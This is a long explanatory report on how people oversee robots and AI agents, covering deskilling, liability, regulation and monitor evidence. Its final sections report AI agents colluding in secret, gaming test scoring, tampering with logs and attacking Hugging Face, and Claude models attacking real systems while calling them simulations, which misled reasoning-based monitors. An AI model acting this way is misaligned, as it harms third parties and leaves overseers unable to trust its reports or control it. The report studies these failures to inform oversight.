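Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who answers an alarm has no such time and must act on very little information. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic responses to failures that develop within seconds, and manual shutdown only where someone has several minutes to understand what the process is doing. For failures between these two, a well-practised response, which for most robots is to hold still, can give the operator more time to understand the problem.

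In the maze experiment by Chiou and colleagues, drivers did best overall when they could switch between joystick and software at will. The researchers combined time and collisions into one score, measured workload, and timed the puzzles that distracted the drivers.

| | Joystick | Software drives to chosen points | Driver can switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time plus 10 seconds per collision | 454 s | 490 s | 419 s |
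| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 47.8 | 35.2 | 41.4 |
| Time per set of puzzles | 41.7 s | 39.5 s | 39.3 s |

The software took 54 seconds longer than the joystick but had 1.82 fewer collisions, so it ranks higher if the penalty for each collision is more than about 30 seconds. A collision could easily justify a penalty that large in a room full of fragile pipework.

The puzzles took 33.2 seconds when people had no robot to drive. They took longer in all three runs with the robot, with no significant difference between the runs, even though drivers were told to put the puzzles first. Letting software steer evidently didn't free the driver's whole attention. Most drivers were more relaxed with the software in charge. They described switching as "more stressful and demanding" but also "more fun", and many preferred it.

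The maze was an easy test of takeover, though. The drivers had already practised with the puzzles and the sensor noise, and had completed an obstacle course in every mode without a collision. They chose when to switch modes, and a run lasted about seven minutes. The result is good evidence that trained, alert people can judge when to take control, but it tells us little about how a bored supervisor would respond to an alarm in the third hour of monitoring.

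A distracted operator may also be too busy to hand control to the software. Chiou and colleagues suggested that software could detect the distraction by comparing the robot's progress towards its goal with the best possible progress. That might work for driving, but it would not distinguish a technician who stops the robot to study a bomb from one who is distracted.

Taking over usually means switching to teleoperation, which can be exhausting. Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues (2022), in *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response*, describe a five-day exercise in Germany that they joined as trainee operators. KHG, the German nuclear industry's emergency response organisation, ran the exercise, and all its robots are fully teleoperated. In the main mission, the operator drove a robot to a mock-up room and opened the door by hooking the handle with a wire loop and reversing. The robot then had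 to climb a ramp, find an object the size of an AA battery, put it in a shielded container, close everything up and leave.

Three trainees did the mission, which took about 65 minutes on average. Two of them needed a team member in the task area to guide them in getting the robot out safely, which would not have been possible in a real radiation accident. The trainees tired quickly and made many unnecessary movements. They had to steer a complicated arm while piecing together the scene from narrow camera views of varying quality, and they considered this demand on attention the main limit on performance.

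Three runs without a comparison can't show that another mode would have been better. But the trainees had been steering for some time and had found an easier warm-up mission helpful, while someone who takes over after hours of watching has had no warm-up. A site could easily provide one by having the supervisor steer the robot through a few harmless movements before any step where a takeover is likely.

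### Nineteen doctors and a polyp detector

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

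| | Before | After, AI off | After, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years' experience. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex and for differences between doctors.

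However, this was an observational study, and other things changed that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Different patients or busier doctors could have lowered the rate, and the study had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The centre with the highest initial rate had the largest fall, as one would expect if its first three months had been unusually good. The rate fell by 15.1 points among the five female doctors and by 2.9 among the 14 men, so a few people may account for much of the result.

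The detection rate with AI switched on is another reason for doubt. In a randomised trial, the same device raised detection by about 20%, yet the Polish doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients with the device than they had before its introduction. The difference could be due to chance, a decline in the doctors' skill too large for the software to offset, or fewer adenomas among the later patients. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

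Even if AI caused the fall, three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the software and were less motivated and focused without it. Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025) that the result was a surprise and also partly blamed over-reliance. If they are right, the doctors could still find adenomas but weren't looking as hard, and more practice may not fix the problem.

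*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, identified the Polish study as the only direct evidence of such skill loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since published a prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, that includes doctors with different levels of experience, so the Polish figures alone are not enough to base a policy on.

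### Pilots who lose track and surgeons who never learn

In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues reported that airline pilots in a simulator could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. These results fit Bainbridge's warning about unused knowledge, but not her emphasis on fading manual control very well. A drill for robot operators should therefore test diagnosis too, for instance by making the operator find out why the arm has stopped before moving it.

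Other people never acquire the skill. The sociologist Matthew Beane studied surgical trainees and found that they often missed out on practice when surgery was done with robots. In open surgery, the senior surgeon needs the trainee's help, so the trainee takes part. With a teleoperated robot, the senior surgeon can control the instruments alone from the console while the trainee watches. Some trainees became skilled anyway, partly through simulators and videos and partly by operating with less supervision than they were supposed to have.

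Here teleoperation caused the problem, and no software had taken over any of the surgery. A hospital that rejects autonomous surgery to preserve human skill could still run out of skilled surgeons if its best surgeons always control the robot. Recording how many minutes each trainee spends in control would at least reveal the shortage. Nuclear sites face a similar problem as their experts retire. *Towards advanced robotic manipulation for nuclear decommissioning* (Marturi, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2016) reports that novices improved rapidly with training, but only on basic tasks.

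### Manual work, simulators and rehearsed failures

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt this remedy. The doctors did 47% of their later colonoscopies without AI, far more manual work than most automated sites would schedule, and their detection rate still fell. Either manual practice doesn't prevent the decline or the decline had another cause.

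It still makes sense to schedule time for operators to steer the robot manually, as long as they practise the control method they would fall back on. In the bomb disposal experiment at MIT, practice with one method didn't carry over to another. Operators should practise on steps where mistakes are harmless, such as putting a piece of pipe in a drum, and rehearse the dangerous cut on a replica.

Operators can learn how a machine generally behaves on a simple simulator, but they need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general strategies, with practice on rare faults that the trainer knows about but the trainee doesn't. Trainers also have to include ordinary mistakes, such as the wrong pipe order that the Fukushima crew never encountered in training.

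Planted errors can also keep operators alert, but Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to do this, because operators would stop trusting it. They might then do all the work themselves and check the computer as well. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which computer help made performance worse for this reason. Telling operators straight after each planted error that it was a test avoids most of the problem. Suppose the software mislabels one pipe in 1,000, and the team plants a wrong label on one in 100 with the saw locked. The operator then sees about eleven errors per 1,000 pipes, which is a reason to keep looking, but knows that only one was real.

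None of the 18 experiments in the pooled analysis gave people practice with software failures beforehand, so their results may exaggerate the danger for crews who rehearse. Testing this would require comparing crews who have rehearsed with crews who have not.

### How many robots can one person supervise?

In the German exercise, every robot had its own operator, including the small one that only carried a camera. If software does most of the steering, one person can supervise several robots, until two of them need help at once. Suppose each of *N* robots calls for help at random λ times an hour and each call occupies the operator for *t* hours. The chance that another robot calls while the operator is busy is then about

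$$P = 1 - e^{-(N-1)\lambda t}$$

If each robot calls the operator once an hour on average and each call takes five minutes, the chance that another robot calls while the operator is busy is 8% with two robots, 22% with four and 53% with ten. A site that accepts at most a 10% chance could give each operator two robots. If the operator needs another five minutes per call to work out what the robot was doing, the chance with two robots rises to 15%, which is over the site's limit, so each robot needs its own operator.

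These numbers matter most for robots that can't wait for help. If a robot can safely hold still for an hour, a second call only causes a delay. If it is holding a bleeding vessel, the operator shouldn't be supervising anything else. But an operator with a single, very reliable robot is back to watching a screen where nothing happens, and needs other work on the same job, such as checking the pictures for the next step. The formula also leaves out shared software faults, which could stop all ten robots at once.

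### When to retrain

None of these studies tested how much decline should trigger retraining, so a site has to set that threshold based on the job. Some steps have a time limit. In the pipe job, for example, the saw reaches the next pipe in four seconds. An operator who could stop it in 3.2 seconds when they qualified would have no margin left after slowing by 25%. The site might order retraining at 3.6 seconds, while the operator can still stop the saw in time.

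For others, the limit is the probability of catching an error. The teleoperator in the earlier comparison of expected losses caught 80% of errors. If each uncaught error causes 2,000 units of harm, autonomous operation becomes the better choice when the teleoperator catches fewer than about 69%. Retraining should therefore start well above that, perhaps at 75%.

Ordinary work rarely provides enough data to detect such a decline in one person. A hospital would need about 820 colonoscopies before and 820 after to reliably detect a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in a single doctor. The Polish doctors averaged 42 before and 34 after without AI. Drills are more informative because the site can choose how often to run them and make them hard enough to reveal a difference.

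A simple rule would be to retrain anyone who fails at least two of their last ten drills. In any set of ten, a competent operator who passes 95% of drills would have about a 9% chance of being retrained unnecessarily, and an operator who has slipped to passing 70% would have about an 85% chance of being retrained. Retraining after a single failure in ten would raise those chances to 40% and 97%. That may be worth it for an irreversible step, since an unnecessary day on the simulator is a small loss compared with a flooded room.

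Some drills should be unannounced and late in a shift, because an operator who does well at the start may not do so after three quiet hours. To requalify, the operator could meet a standard like the one in the maze experiment, which required a run without collisions in every mode, with distractions and sensor noise. Until the operator passes, the site should plan as if nobody could take over, and allow the robot only steps it can finish or abandon safely on its own.

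## Recording decisions and deciding who answers for harm

Suppose that, despite drills and stop buttons, the robot in the pipe job cuts a pipe that still carries contaminated water, and the water gives a worker in the next room a harmful dose of radiation. The screen had shown the pipe as empty because a contractor had loaded an out-of-date drawing. Asking who is responsible can mean asking who caused the harm, who could have prevented it, or who must pay or answer for it. The control mode affects some of these answers much more than others.

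| | Teleoperation | Supervised control | Autonomous operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What led directly to the cut | Operator steered the saw into a pipe labelled empty | Software proposed the cut and the operator approved it | Software chose the pipe and cut it |
| Who could have prevented it | Contractor; operator, if the camera showed signs of a live pipe | Contractor; operator, if there was time to check | Contractor; whoever allowed cuts without a check |
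| Who compensates the worker in Britain | The site | The site | The site |

The last row never changes because British law makes the company that holds a nuclear site's licence liable for radiation injuries, whoever was at fault. How much control the operator had therefore doesn't affect the worker's compensation, but it might affect the operator's career and the site's chance of fixing the right problem.

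### Can there be nobody to blame?

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can act in ways that nobody controls well enough to deserve blame. Normally, an operator who follows a machine's manual accepts responsibility for the result, because the manual describes what the machine will do. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. But a machine that keeps learning after delivery may do things that neither the operator nor the manufacturer could predict.

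In one of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth remotely steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. Matthias holds that nobody is to blame and that society bears the loss. If the vehicle instead steers itself into the hole, the operator gave no command, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gathered on Mars.

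A teleoperator who has only a wrong label and a blurred picture isn't much better off than that technician. But in the pipe accident somebody loaded the wrong drawing, so there is no responsibility gap in any mode. A gap would appear only if the software went wrong in a way nobody could foresee, for instance by learning on site to classify rusty pipes as empty.

Even then, the argument seems hasty. Nobody could have predicted that particular mistake, but the site knew the software would make some mistakes and still let it cut without a check. Matthias rejects a similar reply about software that diagnoses lung cancer, that a human expert could verify each diagnosis, because the software is meant for places that have no expert and nobody would need it if they had one. His reason doesn't apply to hazardous robotics, where a site needs the robot to keep people away from radiation and would still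 need it if a person approved every cut. A site that has nobody approve the cuts has created the gap itself. It can also narrow the gap by stopping the software from learning between updates, so that somebody has tested the version that cuts the pipe.

### A person in the loop may not be in control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for meaningful human control. "Tracking" requires the whole system, including its operators, to respond to the relevant facts and to people's moral reasons. "Tracing" requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on does not have meaningful control, despite being in the loop.

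A site can test for tracking by asking whether the robot would have acted differently if the facts had been different. In the pipe accident, the screen would have shown the pipe as empty whether or not it was, so all three modes fail the test unless the operator or the software had another source of information. An autonomous robot that could sense water moving in the pipe and stop the blade would do better than a teleoperated one that couldn't.

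Good test results don't guarantee tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies until someone realised it was detecting snow in the background. Software trained in a room where workers had tagged the empty pipes might likewise be detecting the tags rather than the empty pipes.

Tracing can lead to an earlier decision, as when a drunk driver is responsible for having chosen to drink. Under teleoperation or supervised control, it might lead to an operator who knew that the labels came from a drawing but skipped the check. Under autonomous operation, it might lead to the manager who authorised unattended cutting. If nobody understood where the labels came from, the system fails this condition in every mode.

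One informed person anywhere in the chain can satisfy the tracing condition, even a designer who left the company years ago. So a site would do better to name, before work starts, the person who answers for each irreversible step.

### Why the operator tends to get the blame

Matthias worries that nobody will deserve the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, warns that the blame may fall on the nearest person, who may have had little control. Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact to protect the driver.

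In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Workers had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of an important water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error, although managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the clogged pipe that set off the accident.

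Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. A few famous cases also can't show how often operators get more than their share of the blame. The safety driver was also partly at fault when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable, while the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver had been looking at a phone, so this was not simply scapegoating, but Uber had relied on one person to watch a car that mostly drove itself, a job people do badly.

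The nearest person would probably get the blame for the pipe accident in every mode: the teleoperator for steering, the supervisor for approving the cut, and under autonomous operation whoever started the robot that morning. The supervisor may be in the worst position, because the log contains an explicit approval. If the site expects 200 approvals an hour, the supervisor has 18 seconds for each. If checking a label against a current drawing takes a minute, the site's managers have in effect decided that most labels will go unchecked. The approval step then does more to protect those managers from blame than to keep the worker in the next room safe.

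### What the record must hold

Teleoperation makes it easier to establish who did what, because one person commands every movement. But that person relies on a screen and on equipment that other people have set up. A frozen picture, a badly calibrated controller or a wrongly assembled tool, like the pipes put in the wrong order at Fukushima, can cause harm no matter how well the operator steers.

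Delay can also make a quick operator look slow. Suppose pictures take 1.5 seconds to reach the operator and commands take 0.5 seconds to reach the robot. Water appears in front of the camera at 10.0 seconds and on the operator's screen at 11.5. The operator releases the trigger at 12.1, and the robot receives the stop command at 12.6. The robot's log shows 2.6 seconds between the leak and the command, although the operator reacted in 0.6. An investigator therefore needs to know when the water appeared on the screen. If the console didn't log that, the investigator has to compare the console's clock with the robot's, and a one-second disagreement between them would be larger than the reaction time in dispute.

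| Record | What to keep | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Hand movements, clicks and approvals, and the commands that reached the robot | Whether a movement came from the operator or from software |
| Sensor view | Pictures and readings as the screen showed them, as well as the originals | Whether the operator could have seen the hazard |
| Software state | Version, settings, drawings, labels and planned movements | Whether the software misread the scene or planned badly |
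| Warnings | Every alarm, and when someone acknowledged it | Whether anyone knew of the danger, or false alarms had buried the real one |
| Handovers | Every change of mode, and who or what started it | Who or what had control when the harm occurred |

The site should also record who set up the equipment and what they checked, because no one could tell from these logs that the contractor had never compared the drawing with the room.

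Without a record of the software's state, a worker may be unable to show that the machine was at fault. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes. The driver cannot find out whether the sensors or the training data caused the failure.

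Storing such records costs little. Four video streams of 5 megabits per second each take up about 72 gigabytes in an eight-hour shift, so a year of 250 shifts would fit on one large hard drive. Staff have a stronger objection than cost, because managers could use a record of every hand movement to punish small slips, and operators who expect this may hide near misses. A site could agree to use the detailed logs only for training, safety measurements and serious incidents. It should store them where neither the operator nor the manufacturer can alter them, and give the operator a copy after an accident.

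### Who pays in surgery and on nuclear sites

In the United States, a patient can sue the surgeon for careless work, the hospital for poor supervision, and the manufacturer for a defective robot or inadequate warnings. Proving which of them was at fault can be difficult. In 2005 a da Vinci robot displayed error messages during Roland Mracek's prostate operation in Pennsylvania, and the surgeon finished with hand-held instruments. Mracek later sued the manufacturer, Intuitive, over lasting injuries. He lost without a trial because he had no expert evidence that a defect in the robot had caused his injuries. Better logs would have given an expert something to examine, though they might not have won the case, since prostate surgery can cause the same injuries when the robot works properly.

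European patients may find it easier to prove that a product was defective. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, courts can presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence.

In 2008, Fred Taylor suffered severe complications after a surgeon removed his prostate with a robot. It was the surgeon's first such operation without an experienced colleague supervising. A jury cleared Intuitive, the robot's manufacturer, but in 2017 Washington State's supreme court ordered a new trial, holding that the jury should have been told that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. This makes sense because the hospital decides who may use the robot.

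Both cases involved teleoperated robots. As software takes over more of the planning and cutting, more of the fault should shift to manufacturers. But if a surgeon has approved the software's plan, the manufacturer will probably argue that the surgeon accepted responsibility for it.

Nuclear law avoids most of these disputes because victims don't have to work out whether the operator, the software or the contractor was to blame. Under Britain's Nuclear Installations Act 1965, the licensee has to compensate people for radiation injuries without proof of fault, and victims generally can't sue the licensee's suppliers. Japan has a similar system, which is why TEPCO pays compensation for the Fukushima accident.

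The drawback of making the site pay for accidents is that suppliers have less reason to make their robots safe. Suppose an extra sensor costs £100,000 and reduces the chance of a £50 million accident from 1% to 0.5%. The sensor is worth £250,000 to the site but nothing to the supplier, so the site has to demand it when buying the robot or make the supplier liable in the contract.

Whatever the control mode, the site licence also requires suitably qualified and experienced people, appointed by the licensee, to control and supervise any operation that may affect safety. The licensee must keep adequate operating records, normally for 30 years, and investigate incidents. Supervised control can meet these conditions because they don't require anyone to steer by hand, but a robot that cuts pipes overnight with nobody watching would be much harder to justify.

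### The rules in late 2026

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires designers of high-risk AI systems to make human oversight possible. The European Commission's *Article 14* states that this oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. According to the text on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, override it, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. They must also remain aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much.

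These requirements are sensible, but a stop button doesn't help an operator who can't recognise the problem in time. Article 14 also doesn't cover a teleoperated arm without AI, even if its operator has a poor view.

None of these duties applied to robots in December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk AI and removed machinery from their direct scope. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive in January 2027, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains.

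| Rule | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI uses that the act lists itself, such as hiring software | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI in regulated products, including surgical robots | From 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | Most industrial robots | From 20 January 2027 |
| New AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation | High-risk AI in those robots | By 2 August 2028 |
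| US Directive 3000.09 | Military weapons with autonomous functions | Issued in 2012, revised in January 2023 |

The European Commission's *AI Act* gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of a high-risk use. Even after the August 2028 deadline, a hospital could buy a new surgical robot that doesn't comply, because a manufacturer that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before then can keep selling it as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

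The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Ståhl and Romani object that, although machinery manufacturers can rely on standards in the meantime, standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. EUROGIP points out that the aim is to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, though much depends on what the Commission writes. A site that buys a robot before the Commission does so can put the logging and oversight requirements in its own contract.

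The retention periods are also short. The AI Act will require providers to keep automatic logs for at least six months. The Machinery Regulation requires data on safety software's decisions to be kept for a year, and makes this data available to regulators rather than to injured workers. A patient whose implant loosens after three years could find that the logs no longer exist.

Many robots used in hazardous work fall outside these rules. The Machinery Regulation excludes some nuclear machinery and machines specially designed for police or military use, so a police bomb robot is probably outside Article 14 too. Other robots work at sites outside the EU, such as Sellafield and Fukushima.

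The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The interface must be understandable to trained operators and show them the state of the system. The directive exempts unarmed platforms, including ordinary bomb disposal robots, and doesn't bind the police.

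### Dallas, 2016

On 7 July 2016 a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas and took cover in a college building. After hours of negotiation, police attached about a pound of explosive to the arm of a bomb disposal robot, steered the robot close to the gunman and set off the charge, killing him. It was apparently the first time American police had used a robot to kill someone deliberately. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers.

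This case has no responsibility gap. The police chief approved the plan, officers steered the robot, and everyone involved understood what the explosive would do. The robot also did what the officers wanted. The operation therefore seems to satisfy both conditions for meaningful human control. However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a system can be under such control and still be used for a wrong goal.

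Whether the killing was justified depends mainly on whether police could safely have waited. The gunman had said he wanted to kill more officers and claimed to have planted bombs, and the police chief argued that any other option would have exposed officers to grave danger. But the gunman was cornered, and the robot gave police a way to approach him without risking an officer. Police normally justify lethal force by citing an immediate threat, and this argument is weaker if they can keep everyone out of the line of fire. It is hard to know from outside whether that was possible in that building.

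Even a perfect log of the robot's commands would show only who moved the arm and when the charge went off, not whether anyone had considered waiting longer or sending the robot in with something less lethal. For a decision like this, police would also need to record which alternatives they considered, why they rejected them and who gave permission. Preferably, someone other than the operator should give permission, because the operator is busy steering the robot and may see the gunman only through its cameras.

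Cities can also decide in advance whether police may use robots to kill. In November 2022, San Francisco's board of supervisors voted to allow it in extreme circumstances, then reversed the decision a week later after public protest. Dallas police had to make that decision during a stand-off, hours after five officers were killed.

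## What is known about people overseeing AI agents

The officers in Dallas knew what their robot would do because they were steering it. Someone who gives a task to an AI agent, an AI system that takes many actions on its own to reach a goal, often knows only what the result should be. To fix a fault in a website, an agent might read fifty files, run a dozen commands, rewrite some code and publish the new version. The person can dictate these steps, approve them, watch them or leave the agent unsupervised.

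### The control modes in software

| Mode | What the person does | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Dictates each action, such as changing one line in a named file | Carries it out |
| Shared control | Writes the code | Completes lines as the person types |
| Supervised control | Approves commands or a plan, watches and can interrupt | Proposes the steps and carries them out |
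| Autonomous operation | Sets the goal and sees the result | Chooses and carries out every step |

Teleoperation is the form of robot control least like overseeing an AI agent, because a sentence can leave much more to interpret than a joystick movement does. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from the AI company Anthropic, gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a program. The agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer.

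Approving an agent's actions is supervised control, even if the person makes the final decision on every command, because the agent has already chosen which command to propose. The person may never learn that a safer one would have done the job. A bomb technician can at least compare a proposed grasp with the camera picture, but someone approving a command has to work out from the text what it will do.

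An AI agent that acts without asking for approval can still be under supervised control if someone watches it closely enough to step in. When that person stops watching, the agent is operating autonomously, even though its software hasn't changed.

### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Much of the evidence on how people use agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers its use in late 2025 and early 2026, when the agent asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

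Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how likely users are to catch a bad action. Someone who approves every command can reject a bad one at the prompt, so they have less reason to interrupt. Part of the increase may therefore come from users making the same corrections by interrupting instead of rejecting commands. Experienced users may also set harder tasks. Many interruptions had little to do with danger. In 32% of them the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was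 slow, stuck or doing too much.

Claude also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did this more often than people interrupted it. This helps only if the agent recognises when it needs help. Robots that call an operator when they are in difficulty have the same weakness.

Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement when there was none.

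### Who catches a dangerous command?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026); the company had earlier reported 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were fine. To find out whether people read the requests, someone has to plant a bad one and see whether they approve it.

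Anthropic tested whether people reviewing an AI agent's permission requests would reject a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. An automatic check that uses an AI model to review each action before it runs blocked 89% of the same commands.

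| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers to the automatic check would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the check's. They caught fewer perhaps because the commands that software misses often look harmless to people.

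Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like the lapse of attention that affects people who watch robots. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the quickest to click.

Independent studies of how often people miss agents' errors are hard to find, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result. It was about to make the automatic check the default, and business customers who use the check complete about 25% more code changes. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk. Programmers protecting their own customer database would probably do better than 14%, though it is hard to believe they would reach 89% on the hundredth request of the day.

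Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose their own mode, perhaps to suit the task. The percentages could also differ because the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other.

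Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have used the automatic check by default. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. The user then has to take over while the agent is behaving oddly, possibly without having followed its work.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. About 1,200 of them were supposed to work separately, but they communicated through an unauthorised message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found. Within four hours, the agents had developed a way to cheat on the whole set of tasks. They then worked together for days to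 get the scoring software to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the scoring software worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, which were only part of what they produced. At ten seconds per message, a person would need about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to read them all. Even an attentive supervisor would have needed software to pick out the important ones.

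Seven percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. A site can protect a robot's log by keeping it away from the operator and manufacturer, but an AI agent's log must also be stored where the agent can't write to it. Otherwise investigators may be reading a log the agent has falsified.

Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, a short visit for an incident involving so many agents. The company could redact parts of their report, but according to the opening statement in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. The Decoder reported that METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the results.

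### Models that entered real systems during tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In each run, a single agent worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours without anyone approving its actions. This is comparable to a robot operating autonomously inside a safety fence that has a gap in it.

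Anthropic could establish what had happened, but only long afterwards. One incident from January came to light in August because an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no other cases as serious. No human team could have read that many transcripts, so the search for oversight failures itself depended on an AI model.

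The models' explanations also misled the company at first. In July it reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. The company based this on Claude's reasoning, in which Claude had regularly called the real internet a simulation. In September it withdrew this account and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

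The new account rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted a model called Claude Mythos 5 from chosen points in its run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown individual results without the earlier history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

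Claude Opus 4.7 failed differently: it identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. A clear list of permitted targets, which none of the instructions contained, might therefore have prevented that incident, but it would have been a less reliable safeguard against Mythos 5.

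Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. New monitors that can block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably, and Claude Code's automatic check would have blocked two of the three. Monitors that review the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Claude Code's check avoids this problem by design, because it receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations.

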